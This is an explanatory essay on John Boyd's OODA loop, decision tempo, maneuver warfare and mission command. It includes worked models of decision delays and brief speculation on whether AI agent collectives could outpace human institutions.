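# OODA loops and tempo: does speed of decision give decentralized forces, and AI collectives, an advantage?

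## Where the theory of decision speed comes from

The OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) loop is a model of how people and organizations make decisions during a conflict. John Boyd (1927–1997), an American fighter pilot and Pentagon analyst, devised the model and held that every party to a conflict keeps repeating these four steps. In the best-known version, the side that completes the cycle faster tends to win, because it keeps changing the situation before its opponent has finished responding to the last change. Boyd began with air combat and extended the idea to armies and then to competition in general. Military writers have concluded that if speed decides the outcome, junior leaders on the spot should act on their own judgment instead of waiting for orders.

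### Boyd and his briefings

Boyd joined the U.S. Air Force in 1951 and retired as a colonel in 1975. In Korea he flew F-86 Sabre jets only as a wingman, the pilot who protects the leader of a formation, and as Hankins (2018) points out, he never fired his guns in combat. His fame as a pilot came from his later years as an instructor at the Air Force's Fighter Weapons School, where he claimed he could beat any incoming student in a mock dogfight within forty seconds.

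He then turned to aircraft design and, with the mathematician Thomas Christie, developed Energy-Maneuverability theory, a method for comparing fighters' performance across the whole range of speeds, altitudes and turning forces. Grant Hammond, Boyd's biographer, recounts in the introduction to Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018) that the calculations showed every Soviet fighter to be more maneuverable than its American counterpart. The finding influenced the design of the F-15 and F-16. Designers had until then prized top speed, but Boyd wanted an aircraft that could quickly change what it was doing. He carried that preference into his later arguments about armies.

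After retiring, Boyd stayed on at the Pentagon as a consultant, accepting one day's pay per pay period because he had to be on the payroll to enter the building. He read military history, then evolutionary biology, physics and the philosophy of science. He never wrote a book, but he left a short essay, "Destruction and Creation" (1976), and several sets of slides. The longest set, *Patterns of Conflict*, was first drafted by 1977 and grew from a ninety-minute talk to 193 slides in its final version of 1987. Together with the essay and the shorter briefings, it makes up *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, which took about fifteen hours to present. Boyd gave more than 1,500 briefings and revised the slides constantly; Hammond has seen 19 versions of the *Discourse*.

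This way of working has made it hard to settle what Boyd meant, so Ian Brown, a Marine officer, and Frans Osinga, a retired Dutch air commodore, transcribed and annotated recordings of his talks. In *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals*, Brown and Osinga (2025) warn that Boyd never drew the simple circle of four boxes that many manuals and websites reproduce. His only sketch of the loop, from 1995, is much more complicated. Brown and Osinga also concede to critics that Boyd relied on secondary histories, picked cases that suited him and never tested the loop as a hypothesis.

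### The four stages

Suppose a driver on a residential street sees a ball roll out from between two parked cars. Seeing the ball is observation. Orientation is how the driver interprets it. An experienced driver expects a child to run after the ball, while a novice may think only of steering around it. The driver then decides to brake and acts by pressing the pedal. The car is now slower and a child may have appeared, so the driver has to look again. The cycle time is the time from first noticing the ball to finishing the braking.

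Unlike the driver in that example, a pilot in air combat has an opponent who is trying to defeat him. Suppose he is turning left with an enemy behind him, and he sees the enemy bank to follow. From the angle of the enemy's wings, his own airspeed and his training, he judges that the enemy will soon have a clear shot if the turn continues, and that his own aircraft can roll from one side to the other more quickly than the enemy's. He decides to reverse the turn and rolls hard to the right. The enemy must now notice the change, work out what it means and reverse as well. If the first pilot changes direction again before the enemy has finished, the enemy is responding to a maneuver that is already over. Getting inside the opponent's loop means changing the situation before the opponent's response to the previous one takes effect. Boyd called such abrupt changes "fast transients". According to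 *A Critique of The Boyd Theory* (Polk 1999), he built the loop on his belief that they, along with the better view from the Sabre's bubble canopy, explained American success over Korea.

Of the four stages, Boyd put the most weight on orientation, the picture of the world through which a person or force interprets what it sees. He included in it genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experience and present circumstances. He had already argued in his 1976 essay that no such picture ever matches reality completely, so anyone who wants to survive must keep taking it apart and rebuilding it. Two forces with identical sensors and radios can therefore respond very differently to the same report, and a force with a badly wrong picture gains little by acting on it quickly. This is why Brown and Osinga object to the popular summary of Boyd's theory as being about speed. They read his main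 theme as adaptability, of which speed is one part.

### Tempo, friction and the two styles of war

Tempo is the pace and rhythm of a side's actions over time, relative to the opponent's. It differs from speed of movement. A column of trucks that drives fast still has a slow tempo if it stops at every junction to wait for instructions. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Warfighting* (1989) acknowledges that no force can keep up a high tempo for long. People tire and fuel runs out, so each side alternates bursts of activity with pauses and tries to place its bursts where they will do the most damage.

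Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist of war, used the word "friction" for everything that makes action in war slower and harder than on paper, such as rain, exhaustion, fear or a message that reaches the wrong unit. Some friction comes from the enemy, the ground or bad luck, but the Marines give equal attention to the friction that a force inflicts on itself through unclear goals, complicated plans, tangled lines of command and poor coordination. Boyd treated friction as a kind of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, and advised commanders to reduce their own friction and increase the enemy's.

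In attrition warfare, a force tries to win by gradually destroying the enemy's soldiers and equipment with superior firepower. Results are roughly proportional to effort, commanders measure progress in numbers, and the side with more resources has the advantage. Control tends to become centralized because attrition depends on massed, accurate fire. In maneuver warfare, a force tries to break the enemy's cohesion, the degree to which the separate actions of a force fit together. It strikes weak points quickly and unexpectedly until the enemy's units can no longer act together, even if they survive. A small effort can bring a large result, but maneuver done badly can end in disaster, whereas losses in attrition tend to stay in proportion to the risks taken.

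Real wars mix attrition and maneuver. The second edition of the U.S. Marine Corps' *Warfighting* (1997) describes them as the ends of a spectrum, placing the Western Front of the First World War near the attrition end and General MacArthur's 1950 landing at Inchon, far behind the North Korean front, near the maneuver end. A single campaign can combine both. In the Pacific during the Second World War, American forces maneuvered across the ocean by skipping from island to island, but fought battles of attrition on the islands where they landed.

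Mission command means telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them decide how. For example, instead of ordering an officer to occupy a certain bridge by six in the morning, a commander would order the officer to keep the enemy from crossing the river, and suggest holding the bridge. If the enemy turns up at a ford two miles downstream, an officer with the first order has to report and wait, while an officer with the second can move at once. The Marines, who called the practice "mission tactics" in 1989, expect subordinates to act without waiting for permission and then tell the commander what they have done, and regard this freedom as the source of high tempo.

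### How the idea spread

Boyd first spread his ideas by word of mouth. For five years he, a retired Air Force colonel, taught maneuver warfare to every Marine officer in the Basic Course at Quantico, Virginia. William Lind, a military adviser to Senator Gary Hart, turned Boyd's slides into practical advice in his *Maneuver Warfare Handbook*. The most important convert was Alfred Gray, a Marine general who, according to the Marine Corps Association's *General Alfred M Gray Jr Warfighting Innovator*, sat through *Patterns of Conflict* several times over the years while Boyd was still developing it.

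Gray issued *Warfighting* in March 1989 as Commandant, the head of the Marine Corps. The short book contains no drills or procedures, and he expected every officer to read all of it more than once. According to a note at the back, which credits Boyd with the loop, the side that consistently finishes the cycle faster gains an advantage that grows with each pass, until events overwhelm the slower side. Charles Krulak, a later Commandant, signed the revised edition in June 1997. The Marines' online library still lists that edition, the U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 1* (1997), as current.

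By 1999 only the Marines had adopted Boyd's full theory of warfare, while the other services had mostly borrowed the loop's four steps to describe how a headquarters works. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers, had promised in their 1996 plan for the future that U.S. forces would achieve "OODA-loop dominance". Polk surveyed the services' manuals three years later and found that the Navy equated its commanders' decision cycle with the loop, the Air Force mentioned Boyd only in passing, and the Army barely mentioned him. The Air Force, in which Boyd had been a colonel, has since given him more credit. In 2025 Air University, its teaching institution, credited him in *April Doctrine Paragon Col John Boyd's Perspective* with continuing influence on all the services.

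Businesses also adopted the loop. *Forbes* and *Harvard Business Review* have discussed it, business schools teach it, and consultants sell it. Psychiatrists, teachers and sports coaches have found their own uses for it. In the commercial version, a firm that can turn a customer's complaint into a changed product in three weeks will keep changing the market before a rival that needs six months can respond, so the rival's new products always address an outdated problem. As in most of the armed forces, the four-box circle and the advice to go around it faster caught on much more than Boyd's ideas about orientation.

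Boyd's influence on the U.S. Army's own turn towards maneuver is disputed. AirLand Battle, the doctrine the Army adopted in 1982 and revised in 1986, told commanders to seize the initiative and strike deep behind an attacking Soviet force. Polk sees Boyd's influence in the 1986 definition of agility, which asks friendly forces to land each blow before the enemy reacts to the last. Hammond reports that Boyd spoke often with General Donn Starry, who oversaw the new doctrine, and with Huba Wass de Czege, one of its main writers. Stephen Robinson, a critic of Boyd, also believes that the Pentagon built key parts of the theory into AirLand Battle, but thinks this was a mistake. According to *#Reviewing The Blind Strategist*, The Strategy Bridge's review of his book, he argues that German generals misled Boyd with flattering accounts of their wartime army, and that the resulting doctrine put too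 much faith in maneuver and too little in destroying the enemy.

The evidence that the Army's doctrine came directly from Boyd is weaker than this agreement between admirer and critic suggests. Polk compares the 1986 manual with a version of Boyd's slides from the same year, but similar wording cannot settle the matter, because many reformers inside and outside the Army were reading the same German history and using the same vocabulary after Vietnam. Boyd's conversations with Starry and Wass de Czege show that he had access to them, but not that he changed their minds. This matters because admirers count the swift American victory over Iraq in 1991 in Boyd's favor. If the Army arrived at its doctrine independently of him, that victory may still support fighting at a high tempo, but it is much weaker evidence for Boyd's explanation of why tempo works.

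### From one pilot to many agents

Some of Boyd's sharpest critics begin with the fact that a fighter pilot performs all four steps alone, while an army divides them among many people. Robert Bateman, an Army captain whose objections Polk reports, argued that a senior ground commander hardly ever observes the enemy directly and can never act on them directly. Instead, the commander sends instructions that start further cycles at lower levels. J. P. Storr, a British major, went further and denied that OODA loops exist in real headquarters, because many decision processes run side by side there.

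These objections seriously weaken the picture of an army as one enormous pilot, but they do less to weaken the narrower claim that a force is in trouble if its responses keep arriving too late. They show that an organization's cycle time depends on how fast its members think, how long they wait for one another, and how much work they must redo because they acted on different assumptions.

The same holds for an AI collective, a group of many AI agents, often copies of one model, working in parallel towards a shared aim. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, reading, writing and using other software, without a person directing each step. Such a group could go from new information to a finished plan in a small fraction of the time a government ministry or army staff would take, since a proposal there may pass through several offices and a weekly meeting before anyone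 signs it. But the agents can duplicate or undo each other's work, or sit idle until another agent delivers a result. The time and effort that go into messages, waiting, duplication and repair are the collective's coordination overhead. If that overhead climbs steeply as the group grows, a large collective could lose much of the speed that each agent has alone.

The opposite could also happen. Armies spend years training their officers alike so that they will read a situation the same way and coordinate with few words. Copies of one model share their training from the start. If that lets them coordinate without exchanging messages, each additional agent might increase the collective's tempo, and the gap between the collective and the institutions facing it would widen with size. But shared training can also mean shared blind spots, and copies may diverge once they have seen different information.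 It is unclear whether the need to coordinate its own members amplifies or erodes an AI collective's speed advantage over human institutions.

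## How a faster decision cycle is supposed to defeat an opponent

A faster decision cycle could defeat an opponent in two ways, which writers on the OODA loop often conflate. The faster side may simply get more done in the same time. Or it may keep changing the situation, so that the slower side acts on an outdated picture, grows confused and eventually stops functioning as a unit. These effects are distinct, because a side can lose to an opponent that makes more moves even when it understands what is happening, and it can be confused by an opponent that is no faster.

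### More moves in the same time

A fairly weak chess player could beat a champion by making two moves for each one of the champion's. The weaker player could attack the champion's queen with one move and take it with the next, before the champion could move it to safety. The champion would see the whole board and understand what went wrong, but couldn't respond in time. Each loss would also leave the champion with fewer pieces to defend the rest, so the weaker player's lead would grow.

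A force with a short cycle time gets something like White's extra move in chess. While the enemy is still carrying out one order, a quick company may seize a hill, bring up its mortars and send a patrol around the flank. A chess move takes effect at once and uses up nothing, but the company needs time to climb the hill, arrives tired and uses up ammunition. An extra move is also worth little to a side with only one good option, and a side that chooses badly will make its mistakes sooner.

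The agile fighter Boyd wanted would have had something close to this advantage. Its pilot could choose which fights to accept and turn so abruptly that an attacker would fly past. But when Boyd extended the idea to conflict in general, his explanation had little to do with the number of moves.

### Acting on an outdated picture

In *Patterns of Conflict*, Boyd recommends operating at a faster tempo than the adversary or, "better yet", getting inside the adversary's loop. He argues that fast transients, or rapid changes in action, make a force hard to read, so the adversary cannot form a mental picture that matches what it faces and its responses become disordered.

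Boyd therefore wanted commanders to "compress own time and stretch-out adversary time". Clear sensors, quick decisions and fast weapons shorten a force's own cycle. Decoys, radio jamming and blocked roads can lengthen the adversary's cycle by distorting what it observes or obstructing its actions. Either method works, because only the ratio between the two cycle times matters here. If both sides need 30 minutes, one can gain a three-to-two advantage by cutting its own cycle to 20 minutes or by lengthening the other's to 45.

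Boyd expected a faster decision cycle to disorient and overload the opponent. He defined disorientation as a mismatch between the events a side observes or expects and the events it must react to. Surprise is the disorientation that follows an extreme change in a short time, and shock is a paralyzing degree of that disorientation. Overload means more threatening events than a person or staff can cope with.

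Suppose a headquarters hears that enemy tanks have reached a village and sends its reserve there. By the time the reserve arrives, the tanks have left, and a new report puts them at a bridge ten miles behind the front. The headquarters turns the reserve around. When the bridge is also empty, the staff begin to doubt every report and ask for confirmation before acting, which adds 15 minutes to each cycle. Units at the front tire of waiting and act alone, each with a different idea of where the enemy is. Boyd wanted to break an opponent into many such "non-cooperative centers of gravity", parts that no longer work together even though each may still fight well.

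*Colonel John Boyds Thoughts on Disruption* describes a spiral that runs from uncertainty and doubt through confusion, disorder, fear and panic to chaos. Even the doubt at the start of this spiral slows an opponent's orientation and makes its decisions worse, so a modest gap in cycle time could widen without further effort by the faster side.

Boyd defined these states but did not measure them, so it takes evidence from wars and experiments to show whether real armies deteriorate through all of them. The process can also stop early. A garrison with standing orders to hold a fortress hardly needs a fresh picture of the battle, so it is harder to disorient. A staff that realizes its information is out of date can stop chasing reports and fall back on a simple plan. It will miss opportunities but keep its units working together.

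### Cycles of 10 and 30 minutes

Suppose Blue has a cycle time of 10 minutes and Red one of 30, and each side looks at the situation once, at the start of its cycle. Both look at noon. Blue acts at 12:10, 12:20 and 12:30, each time on information 10 minutes old. Red first acts at 12:30, on information that is 30 minutes old and predates all of Blue's moves, two of which have already changed the situation while a third is taking effect. Red doesn't act again until 13:00, and by then the information behind its 12:30 action is an hour old. The information behind Blue's most recent action is never more than 20 minutes old.

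How much a faster cycle matters depends on how often the situation changes. Suppose each change requires a new response, and a side does the wrong thing until its response takes effect. If a change comes at a random moment, Blue next looks 5 minutes later on average and then needs 10 minutes to act, so its average delay is 15 minutes. Red's is 45 minutes. We can use these delays to calculate how much of the time each side is doing the right thing.

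| Time between changes | Blue is doing the right thing | Red is doing the right thing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 94% of the time | 81% of the time |
| 1 hour | 75% | 25% |
| 30 minutes | 50% | never |
| 10 minutes | never | never |

When the situation changes every half hour, Red always responds to the situation before last, and Blue is inside Red's loop. When it changes only every four hours, Red spends 45 minutes out of every 240 catching up and is otherwise as well placed as Blue. Blue still completes three cycles for each of Red's, but in most of them it only confirms that nothing has happened. The advantage also disappears if the situation changes every ten minutes, because neither side can keep up. Both would then do better with a plan that did not depend on the latest information.

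Blue can cause the changes itself, as Boyd wanted, but only as fast as its forces can act. If tanks need three hours to reach any place that matters, a 10-minute staff procedure gives Blue a full cycle of 190 minutes against Red's 210. Saving 20 minutes of staff work therefore shortens the cycle by less than a tenth. Cycles also generally lengthen at higher levels of command.

### Boyd's last diagram

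*Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (2025), by HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, traces Boyd's influence on network-centric warfare, the American and NATO effort from the mid-1990s to speed up decisions by sharing information across a force. Like Brown and Osinga, Boyd's close associates object that speed alone was never the point. Chuck Spinney, in *Speed versus Quickness* (2015), argues that Boyd cared about initiative, meaning control over the pace and shape of events, and that people confuse this with speed.

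Their best evidence is Boyd's 1995 diagram. Chet Richards, who published Spinney's note and made the computer graphic from Boyd's pencil draft, found that the phrase "OODA loop" appears alone on only five of the 319 earlier slides, and that none of them defines it. Boyd had nearly always written of operating "inside" someone else's loops. The 2018 edition of his slides cut off part of the diagram, but Air University's *Errata* has the full version.

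The diagram has observation, orientation, decision and action in a row, with arrows marked "feed forward" between them. Inside orientation, Boyd linked what people have inherited and learned with new information and with the process of taking ideas apart and recombining them. He labeled decision a "hypothesis" and action a "test", so a decision is a guess about what will work, and acting on it tests the guess. Feedback arrows lead from decision and action back to observation, so the results inform the next guess.

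Two more arrows, marked "implicit guidance and control", start at orientation. One goes back to observation, because what people expect affects where they look. The other goes straight to action, skipping the decision stage. Dean Lenane's *The Long Slow OODA Loop* gives a Second World War example. American Corsair pilots knew that the Japanese Zero turned poorly to the right in a fast dive. With a Zero behind them in a dive, they turned right without weighing alternatives, let it go past and came back in behind it.

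This direct path skips a stage, but it works only for people who have already learned the right response. Richards thinks Boyd drew the diagram to explain how people choose which skills to make automatic, since nobody has time to train for everything. In Slightly East of New's *Boyd's OODA "Loop," Really Final Edition*, he calls the diagram a schematic of three interacting processes. On this reading, a force gets its speed mostly from preparation before the fight, and telling an untrained force to decide faster will help little.

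An article in Small Wars Journal points out that automatic responses are efficient but predictable, so an enemy who learned that Corsairs always turn right could wait for them there. Another danger is that orientation feeds back into observation, so people tend to notice whatever confirms their beliefs. Spinney and his colleagues called this "incestuous amplification". It can happen without any action by an enemy, and a force caught in it may go around its loop very quickly without learning anything.

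### Speed, initiative and timing

Spinney illustrates the difference between speed and initiative with two adversaries, A and B, where B normally has the faster loop. A spends months persuading B that an attack will come at one place, while secretly monitoring how well the deception is working, and then attacks somewhere else. B responds at once but rushes the wrong way, so its speed takes it further from where it needs to be. When B discovers the error, it may panic.

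Spinney's example is the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies invented an army under General Patton to suggest a landing at the Pas de Calais, and could check from decoded German messages whether Hitler and his staff believed in it. German armored reserves stayed away from Normandy long enough for the Allies to secure their beachhead. Spinney thinks the German units in Normandy went through their OODA loops faster than the Allied units throughout. He thinks this speed later helped many of them escape, but could not make up for the high command's mistaken picture of Allied plans.

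The example shows that a slower side can win by shaping its opponent's orientation. Spinney is less convincing when he writes that Boyd would have credited A with the "quicker" loop because A controlled events. If controlling events makes a loop quick, then the side with the quicker loop wins almost by definition, and no battle could count against the theory. Richards does something similar when he explains Wellington's victories over Napoleon's marshals by saying that Wellington nearly always operated inside their loops. A test of the theory has to measure cycle times separately from the outcome, as in the case of Blue and Red, and by that measure B was faster but lost.

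Other writers emphasize timing. Alastair Luft, a Canadian officer, argues in *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (The Strategy Bridge, 2020) that a force should act when its opponent is least able to respond. He borrows the term "half-beat" from the martial artist Bruce Lee. A boxer is briefly off balance between landing a jab and throwing the next punch, and a blow at that instant does the most harm. A fighter can create such moments by moving slowly until the opponent has adjusted to the rhythm and then speeding up, or by starting fast and holding back the last blow so that the opponent commits to a defense too early.

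Luft also lists cases in which fast action failed. In the Schlieffen Plan, with which Germany hoped to defeat France quickly in 1914, speed could not make up for a lack of flexibility. In late 1950, weeks after the landing at Inchon, General MacArthur hurried his forces deep into North Korea, drew China into the war and suffered a series of defeats. These cases show that haste can lead to defeat, but they are weak evidence about timing itself. MacArthur's main error was misjudging what China would do, and a later advance on the same assumption might have ended no better.

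Lenane, a car industry executive, makes the case for patience. The Mongol general Subutai placed agents in towns he meant to conquer up to ten years in advance to learn their defenses and supplies. Lenane's most useful example is the 1972 world chess championship between Bobby Fischer and Boris Spassky. Fischer lost the first game, forfeited the second in a dispute over cameras, and had the third moved to a smaller room with no audience. He then played openings he had never used before. By the time Spassky recovered his composure, around the eleventh game, Fischer was far ahead. Since the players took turns, Fischer had no extra moves, and any advantage he gained from his behavior must have come through Spassky's state of mind. But Fischer also had a much higher rating before the match and might have won anyway.

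Much of the disagreement over speed and timing goes away if speed means being able to act soon, rather than always doing so. A short decision cycle lets a force wait when that helps and still use an opening that a slower force would miss. In his introduction to Boyd's slides, Hammond says that Boyd's idea of rapidity included knowing when to slow down. Waiting also gives the opponent time, so it makes sense when a side expects to learn more from the delay than its opponent will.

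A side that cannot slow down may be in more danger than one that is merely slow. In *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021) warn that a military AI command system built mainly for speed might fail to recognize an unexpected event and keep recommending decisions rapidly, so that the consequences pile up before anyone notices.

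### When results come back slowly

Even a side that understands the situation well has to find out whether its actions worked, and that information often arrives late. Berndt Brehmer, a Swedish researcher on military command, thought Boyd's loop neglected this. As Simpson and colleagues summarize his criticism, the loop leaves out the commander's concept, the planning, the conditions for stopping and the delays in the system, and so makes speed look like the goal. Brehmer's revision, the dynamic OODA (DOODA) loop, adds them. A commander can use it to ask how much time goes into waiting for reports, planning, carrying out the order, and waiting for its effects to show. A faster planning staff shortens only the planning.

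Like him, later revisers looked beyond the moment of action. INSS's *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 1*, from the U.S. National Defense University, describes a 2011 version called dOODAc. This version adds the dispositions people have before they observe a situation and the immediate and lasting consequences of their actions, which shape later cycles.

A supply depot shows why late results are a problem. Suppose the depot is 100 tonnes short of its target, and every hour an officer reads a report that is one hour old and sends enough supplies to cover the whole reported shortage. The first convoy fills the depot. The next report predates that convoy, so the officer sends another 100 tonnes, creating a 100-tonne surplus. When the surplus shows up in the reports, the officer removes too much stock. Six hours after the start, the depot is again 100 tonnes short, and the cycle repeats.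 If the officer corrected only half of each reported error, the depot would overshoot by 25 tonnes and then settle at its target. If the officer corrected 120 percent, the swings would grow.

In general, let e(n) be the error at step n, k the share of the reported error that each decision corrects, and d the number of steps by which the reports lag. Then

e(n+1) = e(n) − k · e(n−d)

Substituting e(n) = zⁿ into the rule gives zᵈ⁺¹ − zᵈ + k = 0. The errors die away if every solution z, which may be a complex number, has a size below 1. As k rises from zero, the first solution reaches size 1 when k = 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)), and the error then swings forever with a period of 4d + 2 steps. When d is 1, this period is the depot's six hours. The process is stable only if k is below 1 when d is 1, below 0.62 when d is 2, and below 0.15 when d is 10.

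Ecologists use the same equation for small disturbances in a population whose growth depends on how crowded it was some generations earlier, a model that Simon Levin and Robert May studied in 1976. For a lag of one generation, Bartha, Garab and Krisztin (2012) also find a limit of 1 in *Local stability implies global stability for the 2-dimensional Ricker map*. To correct an error without ever overshooting, k must be smaller still. According to Berezansky and Braverman (2009), in *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems*, it can be no greater than dᵈ/(d+1)ᵈ⁺¹, which is 0.25 when d is 1 and about 0.035 when d is 10.

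Now suppose the depot's reports always take an hour to arrive, however often the officer decides. An officer who decides every six minutes makes ten decisions before the first result arrives, so d rises from 1 to 10 and each correction has to be much smaller.

| Time between decisions | Lag in steps (d) | Upper limit on k for each decision | Upper limit added up over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
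| 30 minutes | 2 | 0.62 | 1.24 |
| 6 minutes | 10 | 0.15 | 1.49 |

Deciding more often helps only a little if reports don't arrive sooner. Making ten times as many decisions raises the correction the officer can safely make in an hour by only about 50%, and no number of decisions can raise it above π/2, or about 1.57. If reports took only six minutes, the officer could decide every six minutes with a lag of one step, and the hourly limit would be 10.

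This limit applies to people who respond to each report as if nothing were already on its way. The officer could escape it by keeping a list of the convoys sent and subtracting them from the reported shortage. Someone who can predict the results of an action does not have to wait for them before taking the next step, so a good orientation can partly replace fast feedback. But an opponent can spoil the predictions by ambushing some convoys or feeding the depot false reports, and the officer will then have to wait for reliable news again.

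## How delegation lets a large force move fast without falling apart

Blue and Red each had a single cycle time, as if one person made all their decisions. In a real army, thousands of leaders observe, decide and act at the same time, and their actions have to work together. In *Patterns of Conflict*, Boyd raised this problem as a "nagging question" about the blitzkrieg, in which German forces broke through with tanks and aircraft and then drove deep into the enemy's rear. He asked how they kept up a rapid pace and changed direction abruptly without losing cohesion.

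### Fast cycles inside slow ones

On a slide called "Blitz operating philosophy", Boyd wrote that every level of a force has its own OODA loop, from a platoon of a few dozen soldiers up to a theater, which covers a whole region of a war. The loop takes longer at higher levels because a senior commander has more events to consider. A platoon leader watching one road might complete a loop in 10 minutes, while a battalion staff that has to weigh reports from a dozen platoons, its fuel supply and the position of its neighbors might need two hours. Boyd wanted the faster rhythm of the lower levels to fit within the slower, larger pattern of the higher ones, so that each level could keep its natural pace while the force held together.

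The platoon completes twelve cycles while the battalion completes one, so the battalion's order has to make sense through all twelve. By the method used earlier for Blue and Red, a staff with a two-hour cycle runs three hours behind on average, which limits what the order can usefully contain. The staff will be right for 21 hours out of 24 about something that changes once a day, such as which river the enemy must not cross. It will always be out of date on something that changes every hour, such as which crossing the enemy is heading for.

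Commanders do best to make the decisions about things that change slowly and delegate the ones about things that change fast. Higher levels of command can work on a slower cycle than the units below them only if they divide decisions this way. If a colonel insists on choosing the crossing point, every platoon has to wait for the staff.

### What it costs to ask permission

In *The Theory of Maneuver Warfare*, the opening chapter of his handbook, Lind claims that only a decentralized military can have a fast OODA loop. If units have to report up a chain of command and wait for orders from the top, the loop will be slow.

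A formula shows how slow. Let h be the number of levels between the person who sees something and the officer who decides, s the time it takes to send a message from one level to the next, and q the time someone at each level needs to read it, make sense of it and pass it on. The report takes h steps up and the order takes h steps down, so asking for a decision adds

2h(s + q)

to the cycle. Suppose a platoon acting alone has a 10-minute cycle, the officer who decides is three levels up, and each step takes 5 minutes in all. The chain of command adds 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 minutes, which turns the 10-minute loop into a 40-minute one. A force like Blue would then be slower than Red.

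Better radios shorten only the time spent sending messages. If each 5-minute step consists of 2 minutes of sending and 3 of handling, instant transmission would still leave 18 of the 30 minutes that six steps add. Handling time also tends to rise as a force grows. If every officer has three direct subordinates, an officer three levels above the platoon leaders is responsible for 27 platoons. If each platoon needs a decision from that officer every 40 minutes, the officer has less than 90 seconds for each one, and requests pile up whenever decisions take longer.

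Messages also lose accuracy on the way. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control* (1996, reissued in 2018 with only its gendered wording changed) says that each person who relays a report delays it and distorts it a little. If each handover preserved the essential point nine times out of ten, the point would survive six handovers, three up as a report and three down as an order, only about 53% of the time. The person who saw the event also knows how doubtful the sighting was, but the report rarely conveys this.

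The manual opens with an invented battle in which a battalion commander follows his platoons as symbols on a screen. He orders one of them up a small valley that looks like a perfect approach, but thorn bushes choke the valley, and the platoon has already spotted a better route 200 yards ahead. His order arrives almost at once, but it is a bad order because the map shows so little. The story proves nothing about real battalions, but it explains why the Marines do not expect better technology to make central control work.

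Even so, Lind's "only" is too strong. A small force with one level of command and a quick staff loses little by deciding centrally. A leader on the spot may also need information that only other leaders have, and getting it takes time. If a platoon leader can decide alone but must first consult a neighboring platoon, then at 5 minutes a step, each round of question and answer takes 10 minutes. With one round, the whole cycle takes 20 minutes, half as long as going through the chain of command. With three rounds it takes 40, so delegation saves no time.

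In general, r rounds of consultation add a delay of 2r(s + q), so delegation is faster only when r is smaller than h. A decentralized force's speed therefore depends on how much its members have to consult one another once they are free to decide. The methods Boyd admired in the German army all reduce the need to consult.

### The mission as a contract

Boyd described the German idea of a mission as an agreement between a superior and a subordinate. The subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent in return for wide freedom in how to do it. A subordinate who thinks the mission is unrealistic or the resources are inadequate has the right to object. Once the two agree, the superior has the right to expect the subordinate to carry out the mission. Most of the bargaining takes place before the fighting, when a ten-minute discussion does little harm.

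The Marines base the same arrangement on the commander's intent, the reason behind a task. In *Warfighting*, every mission has a task and an intent, and the intent takes priority because it usually stays relevant longer. When the enemy in the earlier example turned from the bridge to the ford, holding the bridge became pointless, but keeping the enemy from crossing the river still mattered.

*Command and Control* adds a more general argument, which starts from the Israeli historian Martin van Creveld's claim that an organization with less information than its task requires can either process more information or redesign the task to need less. The U.S. Marine Corps chose to redesign the task. Commanders who specify every movement need to be nearly certain about the ground, the enemy and their own units, but they can do without most of this knowledge if they state a purpose instead, because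 the people who carry out the order will see the situation for themselves.

This argument assumes that the people on the spot can see what matters. A company commander at a ford can judge the depth of the water better than a general at headquarters, but cannot tell whether the crossing is a feint to draw troops away from an attack 50 miles north.

### The main effort

Boyd admitted that the contract settles what one superior and one subordinate expect of each other but does not coordinate a large group of them. Suppose two company commanders both have orders to keep the enemy from crossing a river. When the enemy appears at the ford, both may rush there and leave the bridge open, so the enemy crosses even though each commander has kept the contract.

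Boyd's solution was the *Schwerpunkt*, or main effort. The commander names one action as the most important, and everyone else works out how to help it. If the company at the ford is the main effort, the other company knows without asking that it should guard the bridge to prevent an attack on the first company from behind. Boyd wanted commanders at every level from theater to platoon to name a main effort, each serving that of the level above. To redirect the whole force, a commander then needs to announce only one change, and dozens of units can adjust their own plans.

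The main effort also concentrates strength in one place, which requires leaving others weaker. Supporting attacks keep the enemy busy elsewhere, and Boyd accepted the gaps that open in the thinned sectors as a normal risk. The other risk is that the commander picks the wrong main effort, in which case a force that follows it faithfully will quickly commit itself to the mistake.

### A common outlook

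Neither device works unless people interpret it the same way. "Help the company at the ford" is useful only to officers who agree on what counts as helping. Boyd relied on General Günther Blumentritt, who attributed the German army's methods to officers who had received exactly the same training over long years of peace and who thought and even spoke the same way. Boyd concluded that without a common outlook, superiors cannot give subordinates freedom and still keep the force's actions coherent.

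Blumentritt is a questionable witness. He was a German general describing his own army in 1947, and Robinson's complaint that such men gave Boyd flattering accounts applies to him. But even if he exaggerated how alike German officers were, two people in any army who have learned to read situations the same way need fewer messages to act together.

A common outlook takes a long time to build, and war destroys it by killing the people who share it. General Hermann Balck, whom Lind quotes at length, gave the example of an attack that has to be planned afresh because the most competent division commander has died, even though the situation is almost identical to the last one. Officers were not interchangeable even in an army that trained them alike. Copies of an AI model, by contrast, start with something close to a common outlook.

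### Why Boyd preferred what goes unsaid

Boyd developed this theme in a separate briefing, *Organic Design for Command and Control*. He opened it with American failures, including the evacuation of Saigon, the abandoned 1980 attempt to rescue hostages from Iran, and the military exercises Nifty Nugget and Proud Spirit. The usual response had been to buy more sensors, satellites, computers and communications and connect them in one giant system. Boyd thought commanders should rely instead on "the implicit nature of human beings".

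Boyd argued that menace, ambiguity, rapid change and mistrust increase friction, while trust, simplicity and shared understanding reduce it. Every explicit message takes time to write, send and interpret, and the enemy may intercept it, jam it or forge the next one. Two officers who already picture the situation the same way can do without the message, so they save time and give nothing away. Boyd concluded that the secret of German command lay in what officers left unstated, which gave them "both quickness and security". In the delay formula, a shared picture reduces r, the number of rounds of consultation, at best to zero.

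To create that picture, Boyd wanted people with different skills to go through the same variety of situations together, so that each could watch the others and the changing situation. Over time, they would form similar mental images and learn to trust one another.

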